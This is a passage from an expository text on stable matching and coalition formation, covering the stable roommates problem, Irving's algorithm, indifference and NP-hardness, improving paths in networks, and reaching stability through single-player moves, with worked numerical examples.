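Players placed in the first round can't gain from any deviation. With equal credit, a heavier partner is always better, so the heaviest player's best available partner is the second-heaviest player. If working with that partner isn't worthwhile, the heaviest player does best alone. If the two do pair up, each has the best possible partner. Players placed in the second round could gain only by working with someone from the first round, who would refuse. The same reasoning applies to every later round, so the result is stable.

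Suppose the coins have sizes 5, 2 and 1.5 and $d$ is 2. The player with the coin of size 5 works alone, because that gives 25 and pairing with the next player gives only 24.5. The other two form a pair, which gives them 6.125 each instead of the 4 and 2.25 they would get alone. The procedure guarantees that the resulting structure is stable, but not that it has the highest total. The total here is 37.25, and it would be 51.25 if the players with the two largest coins formed a pair.

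The proof works because coauthors get the same amount from their paper, so they never disagree about which of two papers is better. *The Stable Roommates Problem with Globally Ranked Pairs* (Abraham, Levavi and colleagues) shows more generally that a stable matching exists, and can be found quickly, whenever a single ranking of all possible pairs determines everyone's preferences. Equal credit also means that all players rank partners in the same order, from heaviest to lightest. For that case, *Algorithmic Aspects of Stable Matching Problems* (O'Malley 2007) gives a fast method that allows for indifference and for partners whom a player would refuse.

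### The stable roommates problem

With unequal credit, players no longer agree on who is the best partner. If each player has one coin, finding a stable structure is a version of the stable roommates problem. Each player ranks the others by the payoff from a joint paper and crosses out anyone with whom that payoff would be lower than from working alone.

David Gale and Lloyd Shapley introduced the problem in 1962 and showed that it may have no solution. They also showed that a solution always exists in a two-sided market, such as one where supervisors write papers only with students. A cycle of three like the one above can't arise there, because two of its members would be on the same side and couldn't work together.

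Robert Irving published a fast algorithm for the one-sided problem in 1985. It finds a stable matching or shows that none exists, provided nobody is indifferent between two partners. An example with five players shows how it works. Their coins have sizes 7, 4.1, 3, 1.5 and 1, the share is again 0.8, and they all prefer any partner to working alone.

| Player | Coin | Partners from best to worst |
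|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 3, 4, 1, 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1, 4, 5, 2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1, 2, 5, 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

In the first phase, each player proposes to the best partner left on their list. A player who receives a proposal can count on a partner at least that good, so they cross out everyone ranked below the proposer. Whenever one player crosses out another, the second also crosses out the first.

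1. Player 1 proposes to player 2, who crosses out player 5.
2. Player 2 proposes to player 3, who ranks player 2 last and so crosses out nobody.
3. Player 3 proposes to player 1, who crosses out players 4 and 5.
4. Player 4 can no longer have player 1 and proposes to player 2, who prefers player 4 to player 1 and crosses out player 1.
5. Player 1 proposes to player 3, who has now got their first choice and crosses out everyone else.
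6. Player 2 proposes to player 4, who crosses out player 5.

Players 1 and 3 now form one pair and players 2 and 4 another, which leaves player 5 working alone. This structure is stable.

If player 2's coin is reduced from 4.1 to 3.9, the only change in the rankings is that player 2 now prefers player 1 to player 4. The first phase then matches players 1 and 2 but leaves the other three with two names each. Player 3 prefers 4 to 5, player 4 prefers 5 to 3, and player 5 prefers 3 to 4.

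The second phase deals with such leftovers by looking for a cycle in which each player's second choice is the next player's first choice. All the first choices in the cycle then simultaneously reject the players who rank them first. Irving proved that if the lists contained a stable matching before this step, they still contain one afterwards. The algorithm repeats the step until everyone has one name left or somebody has none. In this game, a single step empties all three lists. Anyone who has received a proposal must have a partner in every stable matching, so no stable structure exists.

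The running time is proportional to the square of the number of players, about as long as it takes to read the lists. With 1,000 players, the lists have about a million entries.

Jimmy Tan discovered that when the algorithm finds no stable matching, there is also a short proof that none exists. Fleiner, Irving and Manlove (2008) explain in *An algorithm for a super-stable roommates problem* that one can always find a stable arrangement if partners may work together half the time. In the first example, the heavy, middle and light players could each spend half their time with each of the other two. Their average payoffs would be 12.93, 5.07 and 2.08, all better than working alone. In every pair, one member already spends all their time with that partner or a better one, and so won't agree to more time together. An odd cycle of three or more such half-time partners proves that no stable matching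 exists.

### Does indifference make the problem hard?

Ackerman and Brânzei claim that when each player has one coin, an algorithm can find a pairwise stable structure, if one exists, in polynomial time. That is, the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of players. The claim follows from Irving's algorithm when no player is indifferent between two options. But players can be indifferent in this game, and the proof for that case doesn't work.

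Suppose player 2's coin in the last example is exactly 4. Player 2 then gets 24.2 from working with either player 1 or player 4. The structure with players 1 and 3 together, players 2 and 4 together and player 5 alone is stable, because player 2 wouldn't strictly gain by joining player 1. Irving and Manlove (2002), in *The Stable Roommates Problem with Ties*, note that a matching is stable in this sense if and only if it is stable under some way of breaking the ties. One could therefore break the ties and run Irving's algorithm, but it finds the stable structure only if one breaks player 2's tie in favor of player 4, and finds none if one breaks it in favor of player 1.

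Always favouring the lighter partner doesn't work either. Suppose three players have coins of sizes 4, 2 and 1. The player with the size-2 coin gets 7.2 from either partner. Breaking this tie in favour of the lighter partner creates the same preference cycle as in the first example, while favouring the heavier partner gives a stable pair of the players with coins 4 and 2. With 10 two-way ties, one can try all 1,024 ways to break them, but with 100 ties there are far too many.

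Eytan Ronn proved that deciding whether a roommates problem in general has a stable matching is NP-complete when players can be indifferent and both members of a blocking pair must strictly gain. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every large case. Irving and Manlove give a shorter proof, which works even if each tie is between only two partners at the top of a player's list.

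Ackerman and Brânzei rely instead on an algorithm from Sandy Scott's doctoral thesis. But Fleiner and colleagues report that Scott's algorithm solves a different problem, in which a pair blocks if one player strictly gains and the other is no worse off, as in Jackson and Wolinsky's rule for new links. With coins of sizes 4, 2 and 1, no structure is stable under this rule, because the indifferent player would agree to leave the heavy partner for the light one. An algorithm for Scott's problem would therefore find no stable structure, even though pairing the two heavier players is stable under Ackerman and Brânzei's definition.

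Their claim could still be true, because preferences in this game all follow from one number per player and the common values of $d$ and the credit share. Restrictions of this kind sometimes make the problem easy. *Stable Roommates with Narcissistic, Single-Peaked, and Single-Crossing Preferences* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studies people who like roommates similar to themselves in one respect, such as preferred room temperature. If everyone is willing to share with anyone, a stable matching always exists and is easy to find, even with ties, but the problem is NP-complete again if people may refuse some roommates.

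Neither result settles the coin game, where a player's payoff rises with the size of the partner's coin until the partner becomes first author, then drops and rises again. For example, at a share of 0.8, a player with a coin of size 1.8 gets 6.27 with a partner whose coin is 1, 3.87 with one whose coin is 2.6, and 9.25 with one whose coin is 5. Ackerman and Brânzei's claim therefore holds when credit is equal or when nobody is indifferent, but it needs a new proof for unequal credit with ties.

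Ties also mean that stable structures can differ in how many players they leave alone. In an example from Irving and Manlove, four players have one stable matching with a single pair and another with two. Finding a stable matching with the most pairs is NP-hard, although every stable matching has at least half as many pairs as the largest. *Extending Stable and Popular Matching Algorithms from Bipartite to Arbitrary Instances* (2024) reports that, under certain unproved assumptions about computational difficulty, no fast method can guarantee more than two-thirds of the maximum, even in two-sided markets.

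### Networks that change one link at a time

Jackson and Alison Watts studied whether pairwise stable networks exist by following the changes that players would make. At each step of an improving path, two players add a link that helps one of them and doesn't hurt the other, or one player cuts a link that they are better off without. Unlike the farsighted players discussed earlier, these players judge each step by its immediate result.

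There are finitely many networks, so a path that never stops must eventually return to a network it has already visited. From any starting network, players therefore either reach a pairwise stable network or can go round in a cycle. If a game has no cycles, it has a pairwise stable network.

The following payoffs show a cycle among three players. Everyone gets 0 if there are no links or if all three links are present.

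| Links | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1–2 and 2–3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2–3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2–3 and 3–1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3–1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 3–1 and 1–2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Starting from the network in the first row, players 2 and 3 add a link, and player 2 then cuts the link with player 1. Next, player 3 links with player 1 and cuts the link with player 2. Player 1 then links with player 2 and cuts the link with player 3, which brings them back to the first network. Players also want to leave the two networks where everyone gets 0, so no network is pairwise stable, even when only one change is allowed at a time.

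One way to rule out cycles is to find a number that rises with every improving step. This number need not be the total payoff. In Jackson and Wolinsky's co-author model, the total fell at every step of the improving path, from 12 to 9.33, but the path still ended in a stable network.

A similar argument to the one for equal credit applies to networks in which connected players share their earnings equally. The procedure selects the connected group that earns the most per member, or the largest such group if several tie, and then repeats with the remaining players. Nobody in the first group can do better, and its members won't admit an outsider who would lower their average. In the earlier example, where two linked players earned 12 in total and three earned at most 13, this produces a linked pair earning 6 each and one player alone.

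A stable network can be hard to find even when we know one exists. Twenty players can form $2^{190}$ networks, or about $10^{57}$, so checking them all is impossible in practice, and an improving path could in principle be very long.

A pairwise stable network is easier to guarantee when links can have any strength between 0 and 1, such as the time two people spend together. Either player can weaken a link alone, but both must agree to strengthen it. Philippe Bich and Lisa Morhaim proved that such a network exists if payoffs change continuously with the strengths and each player's payoff has at most one peak as the strength of any one of their links varies. Intermediate strengths help for the same reason half-time partnerships did in the coin example.

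Herings and Yang Zhan developed a method for computing such networks. They treat each link as a player in an artificial game, start from a version that is easy to solve, and follow its solution as they gradually change the payoffs into the real ones. They also show that, apart from exceptional cases, the number of pairwise stable networks is odd.

### When players have several projects

With 20 players, limiting deviations to one or two players leaves 210 groups to check instead of 1,048,575.

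In the coin model, it is easy to check whether a single player wants to deviate. Under a conservative reaction, the player wants to deviate if the same coins would earn more alone than the player gets from all joint papers. Under a sensitive reaction, this comparison applies to each partner separately, since leaving one paper with a partner means losing all papers with that partner. Under a refined reaction, it applies to each paper separately.

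Checking a pair takes more work. Two players with ten coins each can combine them in 234,662,231 ways, counting those that leave some or all of the coins in solo papers. Under a sensitive reaction, the players must also decide which outsiders to break with, and 18 outsiders give 262,144 possibilities. A fast method would have to avoid going through all these possibilities. Both players must gain and credit isn't transferable, so finding the deviation with the highest total payoff isn't enough.

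Finding a pairwise stable structure reduces to the roommates problem when each player's coins are all the same size, different players have coins of different sizes, nobody is indifferent between options, and the reaction is refined. Each player then values all possible papers with a given partner equally. If two players can both gain by starting several papers together, they can both gain by starting one, with each giving up their least valuable current use of a coin. This case needs a version of Irving's algorithm that allows players to have several partners or several partnerships with the same person, which *On a generalization of the stable roommates problem* (Cechlárová and Fleiner, 2003) provides.

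Different players' coins must differ in size because two players with equal coins might gain from a rotation even when no single new paper would benefit both. The earlier rotation game had no stable structure under a refined reaction.

When players can divide earnings freely, the assumed reaction affects how hard it is to find an outcome in the core. For the threshold task games described earlier, Chalkiadakis and colleagues report that this takes pseudo-polynomial time under a conservative reaction but is NP-hard under a refined one. Pseudo-polynomial time is fast as long as the numbers of units aren't huge.

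Under a conservative reaction, only a deviating group's number of units and current earnings matter, so it is enough to find the group with the lowest current earnings for each number of units. Under a refined reaction, the projects that the group's members share with outsiders also matter.

Under a refined reaction, checking a given outcome against deviations by individuals and pairs takes only pseudo-polynomial time. The hardness result doesn't show that this check is hard, because it is about groups of any size. In outcome A of the construction example, for instance, player 2 has 4 units in the campus and 2 in the hospital. A small task needs 4 units and earns 10, and a large one needs 5 and earns 15.

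| Projects that player 2 leaves | Units freed | Pay kept | Earnings from freed units | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Hospital | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Campus | 4 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Both | 6 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

With many projects, one doesn't need a row for every combination. For each number of freed units, one only needs the combination that gives up the least pay. The same calculation works for a pair, so 20 players require 210 calculations, 20 for single players and 190 for pairs. Comparing totals is enough because players can divide earnings freely. This makes it feasible to check whether an outcome is stable, but finding a stable outcome also requires choosing the projects, and the calculation doesn't show how hard that is.

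If the numbers of units are very large, however, even checking one player is hard. Suppose a player can use all their units on one task worth 100 or divide them among smaller tasks. Deciding whether some combination of smaller tasks earns more than 100 is the knapsack problem, which is NP-complete. Every pairwise test includes this one-player check, so testing pairwise stability is also hard in this case.

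Chalkiadakis and colleagues also show that questions about the core become manageable when the numbers of units are moderate, projects have few members, and reactions don't depend on events far away in the network of partners. Project size affects the difficulty even without deviations. If each player has one unit and projects have at most two members, finding the highest total value is a matching problem, which fast methods can solve. With three-member projects, it is NP-hard.

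The last condition concerns who can work with whom. If these connections form a tree, meaning a network without loops, an algorithm can work from the outermost players inwards. For each outer player with a single possible partner, it records the best result for each number of units the partner might contribute. It needs only these records to compute a similar one for the partner, and it continues inwards in the same way. Chalkiadakis and colleagues show that this method can decide whether an outcome is stable and whether the core is empty, in time polynomial in the number of players and the largest number of units. The method extends to networks that are nearly trees, but the time rises steeply with the number of overlapping loops.

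### Reaching stability one player at a time

Stronger existence results hold if only single players can move. Cohen studies players whose payoff is the sum of what they get from each teammate. If any two teammates get the same payoff from each other, a Nash stable structure always exists, even when players can join several teams.

The proof shows that every move raises half the sum of all payoffs by exactly what the mover gains. Suppose a player leaves teammates worth 2 to them in total and joins teammates worth 5. The player gains 3. Since values are mutual, the old teammates lose 2 in total and the new ones gain 5, so the others also gain 3. The sum of all payoffs therefore rises by 6, and half of it rises by 3. Because this number rises with every move, moves can't continue forever.

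This argument fails for pairs. Suppose two players in different teams each get 4 and would each get 5 if they left to work together. Each gains 1, but their old teammates lose 8 in total, so the sum of all payoffs falls by 6.

Even with single moves, reaching stability may take a very long time. Cohen notes that finding an exactly Nash stable structure is PLS-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems in which each improvement is easy to find but a huge number may be needed. Cohen therefore seeks approximate stability, where no player can gain more than a small amount by moving.

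Cohen mainly asks whether a manager can find such a structure from past records, without knowing people's preferences or trying out new teams. If the records show how much each person got from each teammate, they must cover the kinds of team that a single move away from a stable structure could create. For example, if someone's move would create a finance team of five, the records must include one. Cohen proves that no weaker requirement is enough. If the records show only each person's overall payoff, his method needs more extensive data.

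Players who make moves that benefit them may never settle, even if a stable structure exists. In *Reaching Individually Stable Coalition Structures*, Brandt, Bullinger and Wilczynski (2022) study moves that need the consent of the coalition a player joins. For several kinds of game, they show that it is NP-hard to decide whether any sequence of such moves leads to a stable partition, and similarly hard to decide whether every sequence does. They also give an example with 15 players, each of whom cares only about the size of their coalition, in which no partition is individually stable. The smallest previously known example had 63 players.

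Preferences may also change as players move. In *Causes of Stability in Dynamic Coalition Formation*, Boehmer, Bullinger and Kerkmann (2022) start with two players, one who wants company and one who wants to be alone. With fixed preferences, the first player keeps joining the second, who keeps leaving, and the process never ends. Suppose instead that the first player values the second at 3, and this value falls by 1 each time the second player leaves. After three departures, the first player has no reason to follow. Boehmer and colleagues prove that this kind of resentment makes many such processes end, provided that players never move to a coalition they like less than being alone. Gratitude towards players who join has a similar effect in fewer cases.

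A change in preferences can also upset a stable structure. In *Stability Under Valuation Updates in Coalition Formation*, Frank, Novaković and Romen (2026) ask whether moving only a few players can restore stability. Checking whether a partition is stable against single moves is easy, but deciding whether a stable one exists nearby is NP-complete for all four one-player tests they consider, even if only one player's opinion of one other player has changed.

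The problem is easier if the number of players who may move is small and fixed. With 20 players and at most two moves, there are no more than 160,000 partitions to check. It is also easier when both the old and the new coalition can veto a move. Frank and colleagues show that under this rule, if values are mutual and never zero, moving at most three players is enough, however many players there are.
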